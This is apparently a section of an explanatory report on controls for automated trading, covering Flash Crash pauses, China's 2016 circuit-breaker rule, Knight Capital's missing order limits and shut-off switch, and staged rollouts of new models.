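By July the Bank was saying that AI had increased the risk to the financial system. According to Taaffe-Maguire (2026) in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, the threats the Bank named included a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the debts of AI companies. None of these requires AI to trade badly, so they are not evidence that AI traders herd.

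### Limits that work at machine speed

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was automatic. The exchange's system stops trading when a chain of waiting orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, which gives buyers time to return, traders can add or cancel orders but can't trade. An auction then sets a new price.

The E-mini recovered after the pause, which suggests the pause helped, but the price might have recovered anyway. Many individual shares kept falling despite the pause, so a halt in one market may not protect connected markets.

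Halts prevent people from selling when they most want to, and the prospect of a halt may make them sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day of trading under the rule, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Some people may have rushed to sell before the market closed, though investors were also worried about China's economy and currency.

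Order limits block a bad order before it reaches the market. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such checks take time, which matters when firms compete over microseconds, and a limit that is too tight will block genuine orders.

US rules had required brokers to have such controls since 2011, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's procedures five months before the failure. A written rule is therefore weak evidence that a limit works. A firm can get better evidence by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test copy of its system.

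A shut-off switch limits the damage when other controls fail. Knight had an automatic switch for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router, and its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. At the average rate of loss, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the cost to about $50 million.

Switching off has drawbacks too. Customers' orders go unfilled, and the firm may be left with positions it can't quickly sell. If many firms switch off at once, the market loses its buyers, so a decision that protects one firm can make a crash worse for the others. The regulators found fewer market makers active during parts of the Flash Crash.

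Deliberate delays can give people time to step in, but a tenth of a second between batch auctions is much too short. Lenders and insurers can wait much longer. A lender that approves 2,740 loans a day could use a new model for 5% of them until the first year's outcomes arrive. A hidden flaw would affect decisions on about 50,000 loans instead of a million, but if the model was good, the lender would have missed a year of its benefits on the other 95%.

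A gradual rollout helps only if it includes the conditions that trigger a fault. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the exchange's new program did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages did not test the orders that activated Power Peg.
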